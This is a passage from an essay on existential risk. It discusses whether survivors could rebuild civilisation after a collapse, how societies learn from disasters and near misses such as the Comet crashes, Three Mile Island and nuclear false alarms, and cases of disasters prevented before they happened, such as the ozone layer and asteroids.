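In MacAskill's argument, as the video channel A Happier World summarises it, a catastrophe kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would inherit modern tools, machines and buildings, along with written knowledge of how everything worked. Some would probably be engineers or chemists, who could take surviving machines apart to learn how to copy them. The survivors would also need to mine much less metal, because they could salvage it from the ruins.

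The main obstacle to recovery is a lack of fuel. According to the video, survivors would probably need fossil fuels such as coal before they could make renewable energy equipment, and the easily accessible coal is disappearing. Without it, a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise again. On Twitter, MacAskill (2022) makes an exception for a world that has used up all its fossil fuels, and reports that Dartnell thinks it would be difficult to rebuild industry without them.

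*Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic and treats the accessible fuels as already gone. It mentions charcoal, made from wood, as a possible substitute for coal but leaves open whether this would work. Making charcoal would also compete with growing food for land and labour. Geologists can determine how much coal remains within easy reach, but it is harder to know whether that would be enough, because the answer depends on how many people survived and how efficiently they used it.

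Industry has never been lost worldwide, so history has no example of people rebuilding it from that point. The industrial revolution began in Britain, and later countries could import machines and hire people who knew how to use them. After the bombing of the Second World War, Japan still had engineers, working factories and foreign trade. After a worldwide collapse, an engineer might have to spend the rest of her life growing food. If industry took two or three generations to return, nobody alive would have worked in a factory, and people would have to learn from books the skills that workers used to teach one another.

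### Tolerable institutions

A society can regain its population and its factories but still be a terrible place to live. Haydn Belfield, who has written a chapter on collapse and recovery, raised this concern in a comment on the script that A Happier World posted. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, though he doesn't rule out either. He is more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's.

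Tolerable institutions settle disputes without violence and limit what rulers can do, and both are harder when people are hungry and afraid. Rodriguez expects most fighting to stop once the remaining people have enough to eat, because fighting would then be more dangerous for them than sharing. Her readers objected that people also fight for power or revenge, and that two groups who both want peace may still attack because each fears the other will strike first. One reader added that survivors might regain the use of nuclear or biological weapons before they had restored treaties, law and order or a balance of power.

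*Goliath's Curse*, by the University of Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp, covers the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years (Carrington, 2025, *Self-termination is most likely*). A critical column in Scoop quotes Kemp's view that past collapses were regional and often left most people better off, but that a collapse today would be global.

This partly supports the optimists. If ordinary people often did well after losing a predatory state, the fall of governments need not be a disaster in itself. But those people kept their farms or could move elsewhere, and other states carried on beyond the fallen state's borders. If city dwellers today lost their state, they would also lose water, power and food deliveries.

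Kemp told Carrington that "self-termination is most likely" for present civilisation. That claim is mainly about whether a catastrophe will happen, so people could accept it and still believe that survivors would recover. Peace Magazine's 2026 review of *Goliath's Curse* describes the book as more relevant to ecological dangers than to nuclear annihilation. It also notes that 99.99% of the people who lived in the millennia the book covers are missing from the historical record, which makes it hard to know how most of them fared after a collapse.

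### A second blow

Rodriguez deliberately leaves out the risks of a second catastrophe and of centuries of stagnation ending in extinction. These omissions matter because recovery could take a very long time. A population of 800,000 growing 0.26% a year would need about 3,500 years to return to 8 billion. Even at 1% a year, it would need more than 900 years.

Natural disasters would probably not kill off the survivors within those 3,500 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of natural extinction in any one year is less than 1 in 870,000. That is at most about 0.4% over the whole period. But the estimate is based on people who lived in many places and already knew how to live there. Baum (2023) cautions that it leaves out how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.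 If all the survivors lived in one part of Australia, as Rodriguez imagines at one point, a single drought or epidemic might kill them.

Man-made dangers are harder to dismiss. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats. A pandemic that governments could contain today might then spread unchecked. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' framework, the first catastrophe would weaken the layers of defence against the next.

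A harm that continues could have the same effect. MacAskill finds it hard to see how climate change could lead directly to a collapse of civilisation. In a passage quoted in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he expects terrible suffering in poor tropical countries but thinks temperate regions would be relatively unharmed. His argument again relies on some places escaping the worst. Kemp's chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* describes parts of the climate system that keep changing on their own once they pass a threshold. It reports an assessment in which six of 16 such parts were highly likely to pass their thresholds at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. People who had just survived a war would then have to rebuild while the climate continued to change, with fewer resources for adapting to it.

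### How far beyond the record

A Happier World reports that no known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population, and that the Black Death killed about 10%. The mildest catastrophe Rodriguez considers kills half the population. History therefore offers examples of particular steps in a worldwide recovery, but not of the whole process.

| What would have to return | Closest case | What rests on models or judgement |
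|---|---|---|
| Population | Small groups have grown into large peoples | Whether any single cause could kill every group |
| Farming | Traditional farmers fed large populations for millennia | Harvests in a nuclear winter; how fast other survivors could learn |
| Industry | Britain industrialised with accessible coal | Whether survivors could do it again with salvaged materials and less coal |
| Tolerable institutions | Many people lived well after regional states fell | What would follow if states fell everywhere |

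The case that humanity would survive is fairly strong, because survival requires only that a few groups live as people did for thousands of years. The case that survivors would rebuild industry relies much more on argument, and there is hardly any evidence about what institutions would follow. A catastrophe may therefore prevent recovery without coming close to killing everyone. If it left ten million farmers with no usable coal, for example, humanity might survive but never recover.

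## How societies learn from disasters and near misses

A society can rebuild after a disaster and then suffer the same one again. To avoid that, people must find out what went wrong and change something. Learning of this kind makes repeat prevention possible, and it has five stages:

1. People notice the harm.
2. They find its cause.
3. They devise a remedy.
4. Those who run or regulate the dangerous activity adopt the remedy.
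5. They keep it after memories of the disaster have faded.

A failure at any stage leaves the danger in place.

### The Comet crashes

In 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. A crash like this was bound to be noticed, and the airline grounded its other Comets.

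The cause was much harder to find, because most of the wreckage lay on the seabed. Engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they thought possible, such as an engine fire, and the Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another crashed near Naples, killing 21 people.

This time the government withdrew permission for the Comet to fly. Researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a complete Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 real flights the aircraft had made before the test. Metal fatigue had started a crack at the corner of a window, where the stress was far greater than the designers had calculated. Wreckage that the navy recovered off Elba had failed in a similar way.

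De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test cabin section had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had already used the same section for a strength test at much higher pressure, which happened to make the metal near the windows more resistant to fatigue than it would be in service.

An improved Comet, with a stronger cabin and redesigned windows, entered service in 1958. Other manufacturers studied the findings, and full-scale fatigue tests became normal for new airliners. Engineers still understood fatigue in 1988, but Aloha Airlines' inspections missed cracks in an old Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights. The aircraft lost a large section of its cabin roof, and a flight attendant died. Regulators then tightened the rules for ageing aircraft.

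Airlines and regulators have gone through these stages after many other crashes. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-author Jan Reig Torra estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a fall of about 97% in the death rate. Some of this improvement came from technology that airlines would have wanted anyway, such as more reliable engines, rather than from accident investigations.

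### A lesson learned late and a lesson lost

In March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. They were luckier because the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned his colleagues in writing and proposed new instructions for operators, but these did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident. People had noticed the danger, found its cause and devised a remedy without a disaster, but learning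 failed at the fourth stage.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations so that plants could learn from one another's problems. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, think the institute balances openness and privacy well, since it publishes findings about operating procedures but keeps each plant's rating private. They also report that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all had precursors, often at another plant or in another country.

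According to Blandford and May, nuclear plants more often adopted safety measures that also made them run more efficiently, such as standard procedures, than measures that required immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences. In 1999, the Blayais nuclear plant in France flooded but released no radioactivity. Twelve years later, the tsunami at Fukushima caused a severe accident, a possibility that people had foreseen but disregarded.

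Societies can adopt a lesson and later lose it, as happened with scurvy. In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, found that oranges and lemons cured the disease, and from 1795 the navy issued lemon juice to its sailors. Scurvy almost disappeared from its ships, but nobody yet knew that the cause was a lack of vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less of the vitamin. Hardly anyone noticed that the new juice was less effective, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. An Arctic expedition that set out in 1875 suffered badly from scurvy despite carrying lime juice. Many doctors lost faith in the remedy and blamed tainted meat for the disease, which continued to trouble polar explorers into the twentieth century.

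The navy had skipped the second stage. Without knowing why lemons worked, it could not tell that limes were a poor substitute, and several decades without an outbreak gave it no reason to check.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky believed that people become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he wrote a letter defending his view that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". In the letter (Wildavsky, 1979, *Trial Without Error*), he contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means foreseeing and preventing harms. Resilience, in his sense, means overcoming difficulties after they occur, which includes both recovering and learning from them. In his later medical examples, which the blogger marhar (2007) reproduces, a ban on certain drugs is anticipation, while an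 industry that can create new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience.

"Trial without error" is Wildavsky's name for the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He makes several arguments against it:

- People cannot know how a new thing will turn out before they try it, so the rule would forbid everything new. He thinks the steam engine would never have passed.
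- First models are rarely reliable. If people make fewer trials, they find fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they don't find remain uncorrected.
- The harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, so ruling them out one by one is extremely expensive.
- That expense drives out small organizations and uses up resources that people would need in an emergency. Risk is then concentrated in a few large organizations, and an unexpected failure is more likely to be catastrophic.
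- Doing nothing is risky too. People who give up nuclear power must get their energy from something else, which has its own dangers.

Precautions can also create dangers. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky point out that every safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that threaten safe operation.

The Comet case partly supports Wildavsky, because de Havilland did try to anticipate fatigue and was misled by its own test. But trial and error can include tests in which an error puts no one at risk. Researchers finally found the fault in a water tank, and a better test of the same kind could have revealed it before the first passenger flew.

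People can learn by trial and error only when failures are limited, noticed soon and possible to remedy. Aviation meets all these conditions. A crash kills at most a few hundred people, people know about it within hours, and engineers can modify or ground every similar aircraft. The harm from asbestos was not noticed soon, because the diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure. The harm from carbon dioxide is hard to remedy, because much of the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries after people stop emitting it. An existential catastrophe would be neither limited nor possible to remedy.

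### Errors that nobody can learn from

In an online discussion with Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, Adam Thierer quoted Wildavsky's argument against trial without error from *Searching for Safety* and said his next book would extend this way of thinking to AI. Crawford largely agreed but objected that people can't risk an error when it could be catastrophic, and that an existential catastrophe leaves no way to learn or recover. He thought that the worse the risk, the more careful analysis and planning people need beforehand.

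Bostrom makes the same objection as Crawford, although Crawford accepts Wildavsky's approach for most other risks. The objection goes too far if "catastrophic" includes disasters that leave most people alive, because engineers learned a great deal from Chernobyl. Thierer also accepts restraint for some catastrophic harms, so Crawford and Thierer may disagree less about the principle than about which technologies it applies to.

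Wildavsky thought that people should sometimes act before harm occurs. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagine a society whose institutions or surroundings are so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Its people would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover", rather than only react to those they can overcome. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky also supports guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and says that the choice is usually about how to balance anticipation and resilience. According to the publisher's description of *Searching for Safety* (Wildavsky, 1988), he accepts the need to anticipate large harms but thinks that anticipation usually works less well than resilience.

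However, Wildavsky distrusted people who used the possibility of disaster to justify extra caution. He argued that a proper risk assessment already weighs how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is, and that anyone who then adds "let's be conservative" is covertly introducing the policy they wanted all along. This is a fair objection to counting the same risk twice, but it gives no reason to treat extinction lightly. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, before adding any extra caution or counting future generations.

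His reasons for relying on resilience are also weaker for such a risk. He writes that the more we trust future generations to choose wisely, the less we need to anticipate, but extinction would leave no future generations to trust. He mocks refusing to take risks by comparing it to a gangster film in which a boss warns an underling that "your first mistake will be your last". The warning is absurd for most technologies, as he intended, but it would be literally true for an existential catastrophe.

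Wildavsky's theory therefore allows for preventing unrecoverable harm, but it doesn't explain how to recognise such harm before it happens. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," he writes. He meant this as a warning about how little people can foresee, but if the danger is real, they can rely only on theory and whatever they can learn from lesser failures.

### What rocket launches taught

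Rocket launches are useful for studying how organizations learn, because they fail fairly often and it is usually obvious whether one has succeeded. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) asked whether organizations that launch rockets into orbit improve because of their failures, successes or both.

*Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, describes a study of more than 4,600 launches by companies and government programmes in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. Of these, 426 failed, or about 9%. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome that either happens or doesn't, to relate each launch's chance of failing to the organization's past successes and failures. They allowed the value of each past experience to fade over time.

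Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those with no recorded failures. After a year, they kept 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failure but only 34% of the knowledge they had gained from success. If those rates stayed constant, after five years they would still have about 56% of the knowledge from a failure and less than 1% of the knowledge from a success.

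These percentages come from a statistical model, since nobody measured directly what engineers remembered. Failure may also look more instructive than it is. Organizations that kept losing rockets might close, leaving the ones that had solved their problems in the later data. An unlucky run of failures would tend to be followed by better results even if nobody had learned anything. Still, people plausibly investigate failures more thoroughly than successes, and the space shuttle is a clear example.

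In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission went well, and little investigation followed, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In January 2003 foam broke off again and struck the wing of Columbia, which disintegrated as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned much of the same lesson from the Atlantis flight, but it had counted that flight as a success.

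Madsen and Desai also found that the size of a failure affects how well organizations learn from it. Organizations learned poorly from small failures and near misses, strategy+business reports. Desai advises studying them anyway instead of waiting for a major failure. That is sensible, but his results suggest that organizations seldom do it unprompted.

### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss can mean that a dangerous system escaped disaster by luck, or that the system is safe enough to cope. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers tend to count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them.

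In one experiment, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version. People rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both higher than the manager whose mission failed. This could hinder learning, because an organization that praises lucky managers gives them no reason to change.

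In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked students to operate a simulated Mars rover and paid them according to how well they did. Each day the students chose whether to drive or wait. Only one of the two groups learned that the rover had come through earlier storms. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking a wheel. About 75% of the students who knew about the earlier near misses drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Dillon and Tinsley later reported the result in a *Harvard Business Review* article with Madsen.

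Students in both groups still said that the risk was 40%, although surviving several storms might reasonably have made them more confident. If each storm really had a 40% chance of wrecking a wheel, the rover would come through three in a row only about 22% of the time, so a driver might suspect that the official figure was too high. The groups instead differed in how they felt about the same risk. Dillon's *Close encounters* gives a similar explanation for natural disasters, where near misses seem to change how dangerous an event feels more than how likely people think it is.

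Later studies moved from Mars to more familiar dangers. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes, so training does not seem to remove the effect.

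Dillon found that people who think of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions than people who think of it as a disaster that was avoided. For example, after a falling tree narrowly misses a house, the owner may picture it coming through the bedroom ceiling, or may conclude that the house is in a safe spot. Because the finding compares two ways of thinking about a near miss, it doesn't show that near misses make people more careful than they would have been without any.

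Other evidence suggests that near misses do not always reassure people. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after many residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that summer. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose study Dillon describes, found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. Residents facing a hurricane may behave differently from students steering an imaginary rover.

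### Can near misses replace disasters?

In a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in the blog post *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied, and that managers ignored or misread most of them. Because the finding comes from looking backwards from disasters, we can't use it to estimate how often people learn from near misses. An organization that noticed a near miss and fixed the cause would have avoided the disaster and so would not be in the sample.

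A study of airlines is more informative because it did not start from disasters. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007 to examine whether American aviation could keep improving now that accidents are rare. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study*.

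U.S. airlines learned from near misses under two conditions, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. The near miss had to belong to a recognised category, and people had to know that this category had caused accidents before. Southwest Airlines pilots, for instance, had used a steep, fast approach that worked on earlier flights, and those landings looked like evidence of skill rather than near misses. In March 2000, a Southwest flight landed that way on a short runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

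Even when a danger is well known, near misses may not be enough to prompt preventive action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* describes years of near misses in the same airspace. Investigators later counted 15,214 occasions in roughly the three years before the crash when a helicopter and an airliner came within a nautical mile of each other with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. The data already existed, but the authorities restricted helicopter traffic near the airport only after the fatal collision.

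One way to make near misses harder to dismiss is to calculate how close each one came to disaster. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a programme that does this for incidents at power plants. For each incident, analysts estimate the probability that it would have damaged the reactor core if chance had gone differently. They can then add the probabilities together:

expected accidents = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

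Suppose a country's nuclear plants have 20 incidents in a decade, each with a 1 in 200 chance of melting a core. At that rate, the country should expect 0.1 meltdowns a decade, or about one a century. It can therefore estimate its risk from near misses even if it has never had a meltdown.

The calculation depends on people reporting their near misses and on a good model of what would have happened next. Tjerk van der Schaaf, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, explained in a National Academies volume why many kinds of near miss go unreported. Managers can encourage reporting. At NASA, people reported near misses on unmanned flights more often when the organization put safety above other goals, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Building a good model is harder. Engineers know how a reactor core overheats partly because some cores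 have melted, but they have much less evidence about how a technology that has never failed badly might do so.

Societies can learn about a danger without suffering serious harm. The warning after Davis-Besse was correct and came before the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and researchers found the Comet's fault by testing it in a tank of water. Disasters usually add agreement that the danger is real and willingness to pay for a remedy. Small failures and near misses can add these too, but they do so most reliably when people have already seen the same kind of failure end badly. This makes them less reliable for preventing a first disaster, and an existential catastrophe would have to be prevented the first time.

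## Cases where a disaster was prevented before it happened

If people had never prevented a kind of disaster before it first happened, critics could fairly say that people learn only by getting hurt. In a convincing example of such prevention, people must have acted before the harm occurred, and the harm must have been likely if they had done nothing. Several famous cases meet only one of these conditions.

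### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

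Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected damage to the ozone layer. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, point out that regulators acted on scientific theory alone. The regulators also chose a cheap measure and did not restrict CFCs used as refrigerants and solvents. Few other countries followed, and by the mid-1980s the world was releasing as much ozone-depleting material as it had at the height of the CFC controversy. Morone and Woodhouse thought the necessary international cooperation was unlikely, and that the damage might be somewhat smaller than scientists had first expected.

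In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. The 1974 theory that CFCs destroy ozone had not predicted this ozone hole, because it left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in very cold polar air. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole while governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, so governments relied partly on the original theory. The protocol, agreed in September 1987, at first required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended almost all CFC production.

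In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues reported that, in their simulation, a world that kept increasing its use of CFCs lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. Scientists expect the real ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most places and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

People had already damaged the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) when governments agreed to limit these chemicals worldwide, but the limits prevented a far greater loss, which would have had no precedent. Governments also had advantages that they may not have with other dangers. The ozone hole was alarming but did little immediate harm, only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and chemists could develop substitutes.

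### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox prevented a disaster from recurring, since the disease had already killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Edward Jenner had shown in 1796 that vaccination could protect people. When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, smallpox still caused at least 10 million cases a year. Health workers first vaccinated whole populations, then concentrated on finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating everyone around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

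The eradication of smallpox was an unusually complete success. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, and people in every country have been safer since. But health workers had unusually good conditions for learning. Smallpox causes an obvious rash, so they could see within weeks whether they had stopped an outbreak, and the virus had no animal host in which it could survive unnoticed. If a method failed in one district, they could try another elsewhere.

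### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. No such experiment had hurt anyone, but in 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume.

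The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules the next year. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the rules prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment meant using organisms that were unlikely to survive outside it. Researchers then tested the worst outcomes they could imagine, concentrating on *E. coli* K-12, the bacterium they used most. These tests and thousands of ordinary experiments revealed no harm, so the institutes gradually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules.

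These experiments were probably never likely to cause the feared epidemic. Some critics suspected that scientists played down the danger to continue their work, but Morone and Woodhouse find this unpersuasive. Either way, Asilomar is weak evidence that people can avert a real disaster, but better evidence that they can stop promising research on suspicion alone. Even that was easier because the pause was short and few laboratories could do the work. It would have been much harder to keep up if the tests had confirmed the danger.

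### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, while he and his colleagues were planning the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller was the first to worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. This is the first man-made risk on Bostrom's list. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat that could fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction might spread around the world.

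A fusion reaction started by an atomic bomb could spread through the atmosphere only if it heated the air faster than the air lost energy. Hans Bethe, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, soon concluded that it could not, because very hot air radiates energy away too quickly. The first test went ahead in July 1945. In a detailed report the following year, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated that the energy losses would always exceed the gains. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

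Although there was no disaster to prevent, the physicists examined a danger nobody had ever seen before taking the risk, and they got the right answer. But a few people working in secret during a war decided how much certainty was enough for everyone else. Physicists could also make large errors. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

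### Asteroids

People learned about the danger from asteroids by studying an ancient extinction and an impact on another planet. In the early 1990s geologists linked a huge buried crater in Mexico to the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. In July 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It reached that goal by about 2011, and none of the asteroids of that size found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

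The survey mainly showed that people were already fairly safe from an asteroid impact. It would prevent an impact only if astronomers found a dangerous asteroid early enough for someone to deflect it. NASA tested deflection in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour, and NASA would have counted a change of little more than a minute as a success.

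Good evidence shows that asteroids are a real danger, and people are preparing to prevent an impact before they have suffered a global disaster from one. This is easier than preventing most disasters because an asteroid follows predictable laws and does not respond to what people do, so astronomers can often calculate its path decades ahead. Smaller asteroids that could destroy a city are much harder to find, and astronomers have located fewer than half of those more than 140 metres across.

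### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nuclear war is the most important case and the hardest to classify. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what such weapons do to a city, so preventing their further use is repeat prevention. But a war between nuclear powers, which could kill hundreds of millions of people, would be new. Katzenstein writes in *The Missiles of 1962* (2025) that eighty years without nuclear use would have astonished experts in the late 1940s, when many doubted that civilisation would last much longer.

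The usual explanation is deterrence. If each side can strike back after an attack, neither can gain by starting a war. Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy organization, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on the resulting mixture of "great security and enormous insecurity". War remains possible, but leaders try hard to avoid it because it would be terrible.

Deterrence does not fully explain why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where its immediate opponents had none. Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, attributes much of this restraint to a taboo that has developed against using the weapons. A leader who broke it could expect condemnation at home and abroad, even if no one retaliated.

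Arms control may also have helped prevent nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and banned nuclear tests above ground. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped keep that number low, although some countries also gave up their programmes because of pressure from allies or because bombs were expensive. According to Katzenstein, the two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, while all nuclear states together had about 13,400 in 2020. Most of that reduction came after the Cold War ended, so it cannot explain why nuclear war was avoided in the most dangerous decades.

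Some scholars doubt that nuclear weapons made leaders as cautious as deterrence theory implies. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews four recent books whose authors notice that nuclear-armed states, especially the United States, kept competing for advantage. If being able to retaliate makes a country secure, that country has little reason to keep seeking superiority. The continued competition is a good objection to the idea that nuclear weapons transformed international politics, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that they discouraged war between the states that had them.

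### The missile crisis and the false alarms

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared to invade. The crisis ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a private commitment to remove American missiles from Turkey.

*The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) recounts that Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "between one in three and even". He may have been too pessimistic, but the peaceful ending doesn't prove it, since by his own estimate peace was at least as likely as war.

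The Cuban missile crisis supports the case for restraint, because Kennedy and Khrushchev both compromised once they feared losing control. But they were closer to disaster than they knew. American planners assumed that there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned at a conference in Havana in 1992 that there had been 40,000, and that for several days the local commander had controlled short-range nuclear weapons. Katzenstein reports that McNamara was so shaken he had to steady himself on the table. McNamara concluded that an invasion would almost certainly have started a nuclear war.

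People far from either leader nearly caused disasters of their own:

- On 25 October a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence of a military base. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, signalling that war had begun, and pilots headed for the runway until an officer drove out to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
- On 26 and 27 October an American spy plane strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, but it turned back before they fired.
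- On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had loaded a tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

False alarms continued after the crisis. On 9 November 1979 the North American air defence command, NORAD, reported a Soviet missile attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the report was a mistake, according to the National Security Archive. Routine testing on an overloaded computer had apparently caused the false alarm. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) adds that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and that the warning system malfunctioned three more times within months.

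In the best-known Soviet case, in September 1983, computers at a warning centre near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had instructions to report any apparent attack. He treated the warning as false, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack and partly because the radar operators had no data to confirm a launch. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov later said his chances of being right had been little better than even.

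A false alarm does not start a war by itself. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay on Air & Space Forces Magazine's website, the economist Thomas Schelling writes that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He argues for constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. Time is therefore very important. Borning (1987), a computer scientist, asked whether a country could responsibly fire its missiles on warning of an attack, a policy that would give leaders only minutes to discover that a computer was wrong.

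### How much was luck

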